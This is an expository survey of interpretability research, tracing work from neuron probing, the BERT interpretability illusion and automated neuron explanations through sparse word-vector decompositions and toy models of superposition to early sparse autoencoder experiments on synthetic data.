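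Dalvi and colleagues measured how concentrated each property was by counting the neurons that made up a quarter of the probe's total weight for it. Months of the year needed only a couple of neurons and the end of a sentence fewer than ten, while nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen. The ten words that most activated one neuron were nine months and "presidential". Another neuron's positive and negative activations had different meanings, since it was strongly positive for present-tense verbs such as "supports" and strongly negative for past-tense ones.

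A probe may also find neurons that the network hardly depends on. Dalvi and colleagues trained several networks for the same task on different data and ranked each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another network. Setting the top 50 neurons (2.5% of the total) to zero lowered the translation score (BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 100) by 15 to 20 points, while setting the bottom 50 to zero lowered it by only half a point. Removing neurons in the order given by the part-of-speech probe did less damage than removing them in order of correlation.

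In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues limited each probe to *k* neurons and varied *k*. A feature may have its own neuron if a probe with one neuron predicts it about as well as a probe with many, but it is spread over several neurons if accuracy keeps rising as *k* increases. They found that early layers of large language models use sparse combinations of neurons to represent many features in superposition, while middle layers seemed to have dedicated neurons for some higher-level contextual features.

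A successful one-neuron probe shows that a neuron separates the two classes in the probe's dataset, but the neuron may also respond to other things. For example, a neuron that fires for both French text and recipes would predict French perfectly in a dataset of French and English news.

### One neuron, several apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how easily this kind of mistake happens. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Its final layer produces a list of 768 numbers that summarizes a sentence, and they treated each position in the list as a neuron. They passed more than 600,000 sentences from four collections through the model and looked at the ones that gave each neuron its highest values. For neuron 221, the top sentences had clear themes:

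| Source of the sentences | Common theme of the top sentences |
|---|---|
| Questions on the website Quora | What a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering data set | Historical events, introduced by a date |
| Novels | Someone takes out an object or hands it over |

A researcher who had only the Quora questions would have labelled this a neuron for song meanings. Nothing in the other two collections supports that label, and no obvious description covers all three themes.

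Bolukbasi and colleagues then checked how common this was. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were a neuron's top sentences or a random selection. Both saw a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons and for 27 of 33 random directions, but for only 4 of 29 random selections. Each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections.

They trace the illusion to three causes. First, the collections occupy regions of activation space distinct enough for a linear classifier to tell them apart. Second, sentences on similar subjects lie close together within each region. The sentences farthest in one direction might be questions about songs in the Quora region and sentences with dates in the Wikipedia region. These top sentences resemble each other because they are neighbours, even if no property becomes steadily more common in that direction. Third,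 people see patterns that may not be there, and some annotators found far more than others.

Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each collection into five groups by a neuron's value and counted how often each of 915 common tokens (words or pieces of words) occurred in each group. For 1.9% of the neuron and token pairs, the frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups in all four collections, far more than chance would produce. Within a single collection, the share was between 23% and 30%, so most of the apparent relationships did not hold across all four.

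*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) helps explain why the coordinates in the BERT study did no better than random directions. BERT is a transformer, the design behind most current language models, and the study used coordinates of the vectors that a transformer passes between its layers. These vectors mostly go through linear operations, so rotating the axes would change little. Inside a feed-forward layer, a non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives the axes a special role, so feed-forward neurons might do better than random directions. But the warning about relying on top examples from one data set applies to any kind of unit.

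### Explanations written by a language model

Reading examples by hand is also slow. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to explain every feed-forward neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. The method has three steps:

1. An explainer model receives passages of text with the neuron's activation for each token and writes a short description of what activates the neuron, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe.
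2. A simulator model receives this description and some text, but not the activations, and predicts the activation for each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 is a perfect prediction.

Slightly more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. The method worked less well on larger models.

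A neuron may score low because it responds to many unrelated things, because it responds to one thing that people have no words for, or because GPT-4 missed a simple pattern. GPT-4's explanations were worse than those of human contractors, and scores rose when it revised its explanations after considering possible counterexamples. Counting the low-scoring neurons therefore does not give the number of polysemantic ones.

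A high score isn't conclusive either. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a unit that is active for "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If "stop" occurs eight times in 100 tokens, but only four times after those words, the explanation "the word 'stop'" predicts activity at all eight places and is wrong at four. The correlation is still about 0.69 if activity is either on or off.

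In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues put the explanations through two stricter tests. One checks whether the neuron is active for all texts that mention the concept and for no others. The other intervenes on the neuron to see whether it affects how the model uses the concept. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect. This is a more serious problem than the low average score, because it concerns the neurons that seemed best understood.

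### Training a network to have readable neurons

If most neurons in ordinary models are hard to read, one response is to train models differently. Elhage and colleagues replaced the non-linear function in a transformer's feed-forward layers with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax function turns the layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1 and gives most of the total to the largest values. Each neuron's value is then multiplied by its share, so strongly active neurons suppress weak ones. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (2, 0, 2, 0).

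SoLU also shrinks features that are spread over many neurons, but leaves a feature with its own neuron almost unchanged. For example, the vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length. SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is about a quarter as long.

With no other changes, a SoLU model performed only as well as an ordinary model 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by following SoLU with layer normalization, which rescales each activation vector to a standard size. The resulting models performed about as well as ordinary ones at every size from 1 to 64 layers.

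To measure readability, members of the team spent one or two minutes per neuron looking at text passages that strongly activated it. They marked a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. They judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which kind of model each neuron came from.

| Model size | Interpretable neurons, ordinary model | Interpretable neurons, SoLU model |
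|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | About 35% | About 60% |
| 64 layers (50 billion parameters) | 33% | 42% |

A 16-layer model with the extra normalization but without SoLU was about halfway between the two, so SoLU accounted for only part of the gain. Elhage and colleagues do not know why the gain was smaller at 64 layers. Neurons in large models might represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognize in two minutes.

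The models made some features much easier to find. In a one-layer model, a neuron that responded to base64 text also made further base64 characters more likely, so its effect matched its apparent meaning. Larger models had separate neurons for the word "die" in German, in Dutch and in Afrikaans, and a neuron for numbers that count people. A neuron for hexadecimal text in a small model sometimes corresponded to several neurons in a larger model, each for a particular character. Larger dictionaries later split "base64" into separate cases in a similar way.

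The drawback comes from the normalization step. SoLU shrinks a feature spread over many neurons, but normalization can make it large again. The next layer can then use the feature, even though a researcher who looks at activations before normalization hardly sees it. Elhage and colleagues looked for signs of this in a neuron that seemed to stand for "left" and "right". After normalization, many more of its weak activations had nothing to do with those words. One member of the team sorted these examples informally and without blinding, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

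"Softmax Linear Units" describes its results as moderate evidence for superposition. Performance fell when its activation function made it harder to spread features over neurons, and recovered when normalization made spreading possible again. But normalization can also help training in other ways, and it was originally added for that reason.

Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron's strong activations can all fit one concept while its weaker ones do not. An activation function designed to sharpen strong activations is especially likely to produce such neurons. The increase from 35% to 60% therefore shows that more neurons have a clear main meaning, but these neurons may still respond to other concepts.

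### Why a neuron might serve two features without superposition

Bricken and colleagues found that even models with only one active neuron at a time, and therefore no superposition, can have polysemantic neurons. The losses in their example of one on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive features show why.

At any time, one of the four features is present. All four are equally common, and each is followed by its own token. The model predicts the next token from the neuron's state, and its cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct token.

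If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty, for a loss of 0. In the other three quarters of cases, it can only give each remaining token a probability of 1/3, for a loss of ln 3. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model must always choose between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The table also gives the squared error for the same predictions.

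| The neuron fires for | Cross-entropy loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No feature | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| A, B and C | 0.82 | 0.50 |

Training to reduce cross-entropy thus favours the neuron that responds to two unrelated features, because a neuron provides the most information when it is on half the time. This preference can reverse when some features are more common. If A occurs 70% of the time and the others 10% each, a neuron for A alone gives a loss of 0.33, compared with 0.44 for one shared by A and B. But most features of text are rare, and a neuron for a rare feature has no such advantage.

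Bricken and colleagues at first expected that they could train models with monosemantic neurons. They thought these models would perform much worse but still be valuable for research. From their experiments and this argument, they concluded that forcing activations to be sparse would not work for language models, which are trained with cross-entropy. Squared error gives no advantage to sharing a neuron in this example, as the table shows, and they used it to train their sparse autoencoders on the activations of a finished model.

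## What did sparse decompositions of word vectors and other embeddings find?

Before Bricken and colleagues, computational linguists had looked for sparse components in representations that a model had already learned. They had been doing this with word vectors since 2012. A word vector is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that represents one word. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe learn these lists from large collections of text and give similar lists to words that occur in similar contexts.

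The coordinates have no meaning of their own. Training depends only on the inner products between vectors, which stay the same when all the vectors are rotated together, so the objective does not favour any set of axes. For example, in *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) looked up the GloVe coordinates with the largest values for "mathematics". The words with the most extreme values on one of them were "kashmir", "algorithms", "heat" and "computational".

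### Three ways to make word vectors sparse

In *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding* (2012), Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell wanted word vectors with readable coordinates to predict brain activity from a word's meaning. An earlier system had described each word by its association with 25 hand-picked verbs. For example, "motorbike" scored 0.87 for "ride" and 0 for "taste". These descriptions were easy to read, but 25 verbs cannot represent every concept.

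Murphy and colleagues collected usage counts for about 35,000 words from 16 billion words of web text, compressed the counts, and factorised the result into a dictionary and sparse codes. They required the codes to be non-negative because it is wasteful to store what a word does not mean. Subramanian and colleagues give the example of Pittsburgh, which people might describe by its erratic weather and large bridges, but not by its lack of a Statue of Liberty.

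With 1,000 components, the largest coefficient for "apple" was 0.40, for a component whose top words were fruits such as "raspberry" and "peach". The next three were for music software (0.26), computer processors (0.14) and phone companies (0.13). The fifth (0.11) was for a second fruit component, whose top words included plurals such as "peaches" and "apricots". No component mixed two senses of "apple", but the fruit sense was split between two components. At their best, the sparse codes predicted brain activity about as well as the dense vectors.

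Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, started from finished word vectors, so they didn't need the original text. They minimized

‖x − Da‖² + λ‖a‖₁ + τ‖D‖²

The last term keeps the atoms short, for the same reason that Olshausen and Field's algorithm controlled the length of its atoms. For 300-dimensional vectors, the dictionary had 3,000 atoms, and 91% to 92% of the coefficients were zero.

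That still leaves at least 240 non-zero coefficients per word, almost as many numbers as in the original vector. In another set, vectors of 48 numbers became codes with about 67 non-zero coefficients. The codes were sparse relative to the dictionary, but not short. Even so, on seven tasks, such as classifying news articles, they scored 4.2 points higher on average than the original vectors. A non-negative version with every non-zero coefficient set to 1 gained 4.8 points, so for these tasks it mattered which atoms were active, but not how strongly.

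Subramanian and colleagues replaced the search for codes with a sparse autoencoder. It had 1,000 hidden units and trained on the vectors of 15,000 words, with noise added to the input. The units' values could range only from 0 to 1. In the notation used earlier, the training cost was

‖x − x̂‖² + Σᵢ max(0, āᵢ − 0.15)² + Σᵢ aᵢ(1 − aᵢ)

where āᵢ is the average value of unit *i* over all words, and the first and last terms are also averaged over words. The middle term penalizes units whose average is above 0.15. A unit could satisfy it with a value of 0.15 for every word, which would not be sparse at all. The last term discourages this because it is zero only when a value is exactly 0 or 1. A unit that is fully on for 15% of words and off for the rest pays neither penalty.

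If every unit reaches its target, about 150 are active for a typical word. Subramanian and colleagues call the network *k*-sparse, but unlike Makhzani and Frey's autoencoder, it has no fixed limit on the number of active units. They also tried an L1 penalty, but it had to be very strong to make the units equally coherent, and that made reconstruction worse.

Dictionary size involved a similar compromise. Units were easier to interpret in dictionaries of 2,000 or more, but the codes did much worse on practical tasks. In the extreme case, each word would have its own unit, which would be easy to label but would show nothing about what words have in common.

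### The word intrusion test

To measure whether a coordinate has a recognizable theme, these researchers borrowed a test that Chang and colleagues had introduced in 2009 for topic models, which find themes in collections of documents. In the version that Faruqui and colleagues used, the test has three steps:

1. Choose a coordinate and take the four words with the highest values on it.
2. Add an intruder, which is a word from the bottom half of that coordinate's ranking that is in the top 10% for some other coordinate.
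3. Shuffle the five words and ask a person which one does not belong.

One of their examples was "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", where "identity" is the intruder. Random guesses would be right 20% of the time.

Murphy and colleagues, who used five top words, reported that their sparse components were significantly more coherent than the dense ones. The other two studies gave these scores:

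| Study and starting vectors | Dense vectors | Faruqui and colleagues' sparse codes | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues, four sets combined | 57% | 71% | – |
| Subramanian and colleagues, GloVe | 23.0% | 28.2% | 68.4% |
| Subramanian and colleagues, word2vec | 26.1% | 41.8% | 74.8% |

The same sparse coding method scored 71% when Faruqui and colleagues tested only the 25 coordinates with the highest variance in each set of vectors, but 28% to 42% when Subramanian and colleagues tested a random 300 of the 1,000 coordinates in each sparse code. The scores for dense vectors, for which Subramanian and colleagues tested every coordinate, differ just as much between the studies, so the choice of coordinates probably explains much of the gap. Subramanian and colleagues' results are the better guide to a typical coordinate, and they show ordinary word vectors scoring only slightly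 above chance.

Differences in tuning also favoured SPINE. Subramanian and colleagues chose its settings to maximize an automatic estimate of coherence, which is close to what the intrusion test measures. Faruqui and colleagues had tuned their method to match human ratings of word similarity. But tuning alone probably doesn't explain a gap of more than 30 points.

The test covers only the top of the ranking, as does judging neurons by their strongest activations. It also cannot show whether anything that uses the vectors depends on the theme.

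### Why the senses of a word add up

Word vectors had an apparent flaw, which was that each word had only one vector, however many meanings it had. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, whose journal version appeared in 2018, argued that the different meanings are still present in that vector. For "tie", which can mean an article of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something, they claimed that

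v_tie ≈ α₁v_tie1 + α₂v_tie2 + α₃v_tie3

Here v_tie1 is the vector that "tie" would have if someone had marked every use of its clothing sense in the text as a separate word. The vectors for the other senses are defined the same way, and the coefficients are non-negative. The linear relationship is surprising because the methods that produce word vectors are not linear.

Their explanation starts from a simplified model of text that ignores grammar and word order. Each short window of text has a topic, represented by a vector c, and the probability of each word w in the window is proportional to exp(c · v_w), where v_w is the word's vector. Words whose vectors point in a similar direction to c are therefore likely to appear.

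Arora and colleagues average the vectors of the words in each window that contains a given word, then average the results over all those windows. They prove that multiplying this overall average by a matrix T, which is the same for every word, gives approximately the word's own vector.

The claim about senses follows almost immediately. Suppose 60% of the uses of "tie" mean clothing and 40% mean a drawn match, and let s₁ and s₂ be the average context vectors for the two senses. The average over all uses is 0.6s₁ + 0.4s₂, so

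v_tie ≈ T(0.6s₁ + 0.4s₂) = 0.6Ts₁ + 0.4Ts₂ ≈ 0.6v_tie1 + 0.4v_tie2

In general, each sense's coefficient is its share of the word's uses, so a sense that accounts for 2% of those uses has a coefficient of 0.02.

Several tests supported the theory. In one, Arora and colleagues fitted T on two thirds of the vocabulary and used it to predict the vectors of the remaining words. The average cosine similarity between predicted and actual vectors was 0.94 to 0.96, compared with 0.58 for context averages without T.

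They also created artificial ambiguous words by replacing every occurrence of two unrelated words with a single new one. After retraining, they compared the new word's vector with the weighted sum that the theory predicts. The cosine similarity was about 0.9 with ten pairs and still above 0.7 with 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary.

For real ambiguous words, they estimated a vector for each sense from its dictionary definition and example sentences. The similarity between the word's vector and the closest combination of its sense vectors was 0.72 to 0.76. For three random vectors in 300 dimensions, it would be about 0.1. The match is far from exact, but a few sentences give only a very rough estimate of a sense vector.

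### Atoms of discourse

The formula alone does not determine the senses, because infinitely many sets of vectors add up to v_tie. Arora and colleagues solved this by using K-SVD to decompose the 300-dimensional vectors of all words at once. They called the elements of the resulting dictionary atoms of discourse, since each represents something people talk about. Because all words share a limited dictionary, one atom can represent clothing in "tie", "trousers" and "waistcoat".

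The dictionary had about 2,000 atoms, and each word could use at most five. When they reran the algorithm from different starting points, many of the atoms were nearly the same, and merging the dictionaries gave about the same number of atoms as before. They chose five atoms per word because a higher limit often added atoms that did not match any sense. They also discarded about 100 atoms that seemed meaningless, which either appeared in the codes of many words or were not close to any word.

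For "tie", the algorithm returned five atoms:

| Some of the words nearest to the atom | Apparent topic |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | Clothing |
| season, teams, winning | Sports leagues |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | Match results |
| wires, cables, wiring | Electrical wiring |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo | Opera |

The opera atom has no obvious connection with "tie", and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the last atom or two assigned to a word are often mistakes. Two of the atoms for "tie" relate to a drawn match, and none relates to fastening, unless the one about wires does. Atoms are thus closer to topics than to dictionary senses, and English has far more senses than the 2,000 atoms. Most coefficients were positive, although the algorithm allowed negative ones.

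To compare the method with people, Arora and colleagues devised a "police lineup" test. They took 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses in total and described each sense by eight related words. For one sense of "bat", these included "nocturnal", "wing" and "cave". The task was to pick out a word's true senses from 20 candidates, most of which belonged to other words.

When the algorithm picked four senses per word, 65% of its choices were correct (precision), and it found 75% of the true senses (recall). Arora and colleagues gave the same test to graduate students, and the algorithm did about as well as the non-native speakers, who had seven to ten years of English. With vectors from Murphy and colleagues' method, the same procedure scored 25 points lower on precision and 28 points lower on recall.

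The result is impressive for a method that uses only word vectors, but it depends on more than the atoms. The atoms were too coarse to represent individual senses, so the algorithm also compared each candidate sense with the original word vector.

Research on sparse word vectors continued until at least 2020, when *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* assessed several methods, including SPINE, on medical vocabulary. But from 2018, models such as BERT gave each occurrence of a word its own vector, based on the surrounding text. This probably reduced interest in explaining fixed word vectors, since the best systems no longer relied on them.

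### Adding atoms to faces and captions

Goh's blog post *Decoding The Thought Vector* (2016) cited Arora and colleagues and asked whether the hidden vectors of deeper networks also have a sparse structure. Goh, who later led the study of CLIP's multimodal neurons, considered networks in which an encoder compresses the input into one vector and a decoder produces the output from it. Researchers already knew that some directions in the space of these vectors have meanings. For example, averaging the vectors of several smiling faces gives a "smile vector", and adding this to another face's vector makes the decoder produce that face smiling.

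Goh hypothesized that the whole vector is a sum of such directions. He used K-SVD to learn a dictionary from a variational autoencoder trained on the CelebA faces, and orthogonal matching pursuit to find the codes. Some atoms changed the angle of the head, the lighting or the expression, and others added facial hair or changed the shape of the face. β-VAE had found several of the same factors, but it needed a special training objective, while Goh's method worked on a network that someone else had already trained.

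Goh also applied it to NeuralTalk2, a network that writes captions for photographs. The network captioned a picture of a keyboard and Lego figures as "a group of four different types of computer equipment". The vector for this picture contained an atom for keyboards and another for skateboarders, apparently because of the Lego figures. The network had therefore represented the figures, though not quite correctly, but left them out of the caption.

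In these experiments, Goh tested causal effects by adding atoms to a vector and looking at what the decoder produced. The effects did not always match the labels. One atom made captions describe "a group of" things. A similar atom, which seemed to count up to four, also turned airplanes into knives, and Goh could not explain why. An atom's effect also depended on what the decoder could do with the combination. Combining an atom for statues with the vector for a man on a snowboard produced "a statue of a man riding a horse". Goh suggests that the decoder had never seen a caption about a statue on a snowboard.

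Goh argued that a sparse code lets a vector store many more atoms than it has dimensions. However, he did not compare dictionaries of different sizes, so the experiments provide no evidence that these networks need an overcomplete dictionary. He judged the results by eye on selected examples and published them in a post rather than a formal paper, which may be why few researchers built on the work at the time. The field also moved on to transformers, most of which do not compress the whole input into one vector.

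### One dictionary for every layer of BERT

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied the method to BERT, a transformer whose vectors for "apple" differ from sentence to sentence. They quote an earlier decomposition of the fixed vector for "apple" into 0.09 "dessert", 0.11 "organism", 0.16 "fruit", 0.22 "mobile&IT" and 0.42 "other". The large share for "other" shows how much such a description could leave unexplained.

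Each BERT layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so a component from an early layer can persist in later ones. Yun and colleagues therefore learned a single dictionary for vectors from all layers. The dictionary was overcomplete, with more atoms than the vectors' 768 dimensions, and the codes were non-negative. They found the codes with FISTA, a faster version of ISTA, and gave frequent words such as "the" less weight when updating the dictionary.

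For each atom, they looked at the words and contexts with the highest coefficients in each layer. One atom responded to the word "left". In the input layer, its strongest examples used the word in different senses, such as "left hand" and "left his family". By layer 4, "left" meant "departed" in all the top examples.

To check this, Yun and colleagues used the atom's coefficient in layer 4 to predict whether "left" was a verb in a collection of texts with labelled parts of speech. The F1 score was 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a BERT model trained to label parts of speech and 94.1% for an older tagger. They found it fascinating that one atom did better than supervised systems, although those systems have to label every word and the researchers had selected this atom because it responded to "left".

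Other atoms responded to patterns that emerged in later layers. One represented measurements followed by a conversion in brackets, such as inches and then centimetres. None of its top 200 examples in layers 4 and 6 matched this pattern, but 64.5% did in layer 8 and 95.5% in layer 10. Another responded to repeated text, whatever the words were.

Yun and colleagues tested an atom labelled "consecutive adjectives" by rewriting a sentence from a music review and recording the atom's coefficient in layer 8.

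| Sentence | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Original, with a series of mostly enthusiastic adjectives | 9.5 |
| Different positive adjectives | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives | 8.2 |
| First three adjectives removed | 7.8 |
| Neutral adjectives, such as "electronic" | 6.2 |
| Most adjectives replaced by a marker for unknown words | 5.3 |
| New sentence praising a book with three adjectives | 7.9 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.0 |

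They took this as confirmation of the label, but a narrower label seems to fit the results better. Replacing the adjectives with neutral ones lowered the coefficient more than removing most of the series did. The atom seems to respond to opinions at least as much as to consecutive adjectives, and most of the examples they print for it come from reviews.

Yun and colleagues changed only the text, not the activations, so they did not test whether an atom affects the model's behaviour. *Scaling Monosemanticity* later did this for its features. Yun and colleagues proposed the dictionary as a visualization tool to supplement probes, and supported it mainly with examples instead of measurements across all atoms. This may have limited the paper's influence. Its timing may have too, because it appeared more than a year before Elhage and colleagues' toy models gave researchers a specific reason to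 expect more features than neurons.

### Factorizing the activations of vision networks

In vision, researchers mostly used non-negative matrix factorization, which suits layers whose activations cannot be negative. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), by Olah and colleagues, used it to summarize how a convolutional network processes a single image. A layer in such a network produces a vector at every position in the image, with one entry for each of several hundred channels. Factorization approximates these vectors as sums of a few groups of channels. If there are six groups, an observer can look at six maps, one for each group, instead of hundreds.

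This dictionary is undercomplete. It also applies to only one image, so the groups for two images may not match. The method estimated how much each group contributed to the network's answer by multiplying the group's activations by the gradient of the class score. This linearly approximates the group's effect without testing what happens when the group is removed.

Two later methods made the components reusable. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2021) factorized the activations for many images of the same class. It could then test the components as a set by replacing the real activations with the reconstruction, running the rest of the network and checking whether its predictions stayed the same. CRAFT (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) also tested components individually by varying their coefficients and measuring the effect on the class score. If a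 component seemed to mix several concepts, CRAFT could decompose it further in an earlier layer.

Both methods used far fewer components than the layer had channels. That is reasonable for explaining why a network assigned a picture to a particular class, but it can't reveal more features than there are neurons. Each component also belonged to a single class. The methods influenced research on explaining image classifiers but had less influence on attempts to list everything a network represents, probably because their scope was narrow.

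More recently, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) used factorization to study language models in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*. They factorized the activations of feed-forward layers, requiring only one of the two factors to be non-negative, and found that features with related meanings reuse the same combinations of neurons. They interpret this as evidence that the layer's activations have a hierarchical structure.

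## How did sparse autoencoders come to be used on language models?

Arora and colleagues' account of the senses of "tie" is the earliest reference to superposition in neural networks that Elhage and colleagues know of, and Goh extended the idea to other kinds of vectors. Meanwhile, researchers studying individual neurons in vision networks were trying to explain why some were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. A natural guess was that the other active neurons determine which meaning a polysemantic neuron has. In *Zoom In* (2020), this guess became the superposition hypothesis, which Olah and colleagues used to explain why Inception v1 mixes cars and dogs in the same neurons.

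Nobody has a list of that network's true features, so the example could not prove that the network represents more features than it has neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues therefore built networks for which they had chosen the features.

### A network with too many features to store

In the notation used so far, a is a list of *m* feature values, D contains one direction per feature, and x is an activation with only *d* entries, where *d* is smaller than *m*. The toy network compresses the features and then tries to recover them:

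x = Da,  â = ReLU(Dᵀx + b)

Training adjusts D and b to minimize

Σᵢ Iᵢ(aᵢ − âᵢ)²

averaged over the data, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. Dictionary learning starts from x and has to find both D and a. Here the researchers supply a and observe which D the network learns.

Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. In one experiment, the network had to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions. When every feature was always active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest, much as PCA would. When features were zero 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

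A version without the ReLU never stores more features than it has dimensions, however sparse they are. Its loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖dᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(dⱼ · dᵢ)²

where dᵢ is the direction of feature *i*. The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is the cost of interference, and it grows when directions are not perpendicular.

The ReLU removes part of this error. If only one feature is active, any feature whose direction has a negative inner product with the active one's gets a negative output, which the ReLU sets to zero. A negative bias b does the same for small positive interference. The remaining errors come mostly from inputs with two or more active features. With five independent features that are each active 10% of the time, only 8% of inputs are like this.

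### Why features appear and disappear suddenly

Two features and one dimension are enough to show how storage changes with sparsity. The network can store one feature and drop the other, or store both in opposite directions, as +1 and −1. If it stores both, it reconstructs either feature perfectly when that feature occurs alone, but the two partly cancel when they occur together.

If the two features are equally important and each is active with probability *p*, dropping one gives an average loss of *p*/3 − *p*²/4. The *p*²/4 is subtracted because the network can still output the dropped feature's mean. Storing both in opposite directions, without a bias, gives an average loss of *p*²/3.

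| Probability that a feature is active | Loss if the network drops one feature | Loss if it stores both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.213 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

The two losses are equal at *p* = 4/7, or about 0.57. The best length for the extra feature's direction is 0 on one side of this point and 1 on the other, so a small change in sparsity can switch the best solution. If the extra feature is a tenth as important as the first, the switch happens at *p* = 0.16.

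Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with freezing water. They confirmed it by training ten networks for each combination of sparsity and importance, and found the same sharp boundaries as in their calculation of the losses. The result somewhat encouraged them, because it suggests that every model may have a regime with no superposition.

Features of equal importance and sparsity also form regular shapes. In two dimensions, three such features form an equilateral triangle, like the atoms u₁, u₂ and u₃ in the earlier examples. Larger networks combined opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons in separate groups of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this geometry is partly specific to their toy model.

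The number of features that fit is smaller than the exponential count of nearly perpendicular directions suggests. If each of *m* features is active with probability *p*, about *pm* are active at once, so adding features also adds interference. Inserting *k* = *pm* into the compressed sensing bound gives

d ≥ C m p log(1/p)

For a fixed *p*, the number of features can therefore grow at most in proportion to the number of dimensions. The bound is about 22/*C* features per dimension if each feature is active 1% of the time, and about 145/*C* if each is active 0.1% of the time.

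Networks also have to compute with the features they store. In another experiment, a layer of 40 neurons had to output the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons would cover only 20 features. When the features were common, each neuron served a single feature. As the features became rarer, more neurons served several, and the network still approximated the right answers. Many of these neurons had one main feature and weaker secondary ones, like many neurons in language models.

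These experiments show that superposition can arise in ordinary training. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. The toy data were also designed to have independent, sparse features, which text may not have.

### Three ways to deal with superposition

Elhage and colleagues listed three possible remedies:

1. Train models that have no superposition. In the toy networks, an L1 penalty on the hidden layer is enough, at the cost of a higher loss.
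2. Train an ordinary model and afterwards find an overcomplete dictionary for its activations.
3. Change the model in a way that leaves some superposition but makes the dictionary easier to find.

They expected the first to require a lot of computation, since a model without superposition might need many more neurons to perform as well. One possible way around this was a mixture of experts, a design in which each input uses only some blocks of neurons, so adding neurons takes little extra computation.

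The dictionary approach doesn't affect the model's performance but has other difficulties. Nobody knows how many features to look for. The features are not visible parts of the network, so researchers must work out how they relate to its neurons and weights. The amount of data was the most daunting problem. For a large model, Elhage and colleagues imagined a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, and a dictionary perhaps a thousand times larger than the layer.

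Researchers at Anthropic, the company that employed most of this team, pursued all three. The first lost its appeal after the mixed results of softmax linear units and the example of one neuron with four features. That left dictionaries, and another company was the first to publish signs that a very simple method might find them.

### The first test with known features

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the start-up Conjecture posted an interim report called *Taking Features out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders*. They wanted to know whether an autoencoder with an L1 penalty finds the atoms that generated its data, or only some other set that reconstructs the data equally well. Before the experiment, they thought the second outcome was quite possible.

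Their synthetic data had 256 dimensions and was built from 512 atoms pointing in random directions. Each data vector was the sum of a few atoms with random positive coefficients. To make the data more realistic, they made some atoms more common than others and some likely to occur together. The autoencoder had one hidden layer with a ReLU.

They measured success by the mean max cosine similarity. For each true atom, it takes the cosine similarity of the closest learned atom, then averages the results:

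(1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, d̂ⱼ)

Here dᵢ is a true atom and d̂ⱼ is a learned one. Suppose a learned dictionary has u₁ and u₃ right, but its second atom is at 90 degrees instead of 120. The score is (1 + 0.87 + 1)/3, or about 0.96. In 256 dimensions, a random dictionary of the right size would score about 0.2. Surplus atoms don't lower the score, so a dictionary that contains the true atoms and many useless ones still scores 1.

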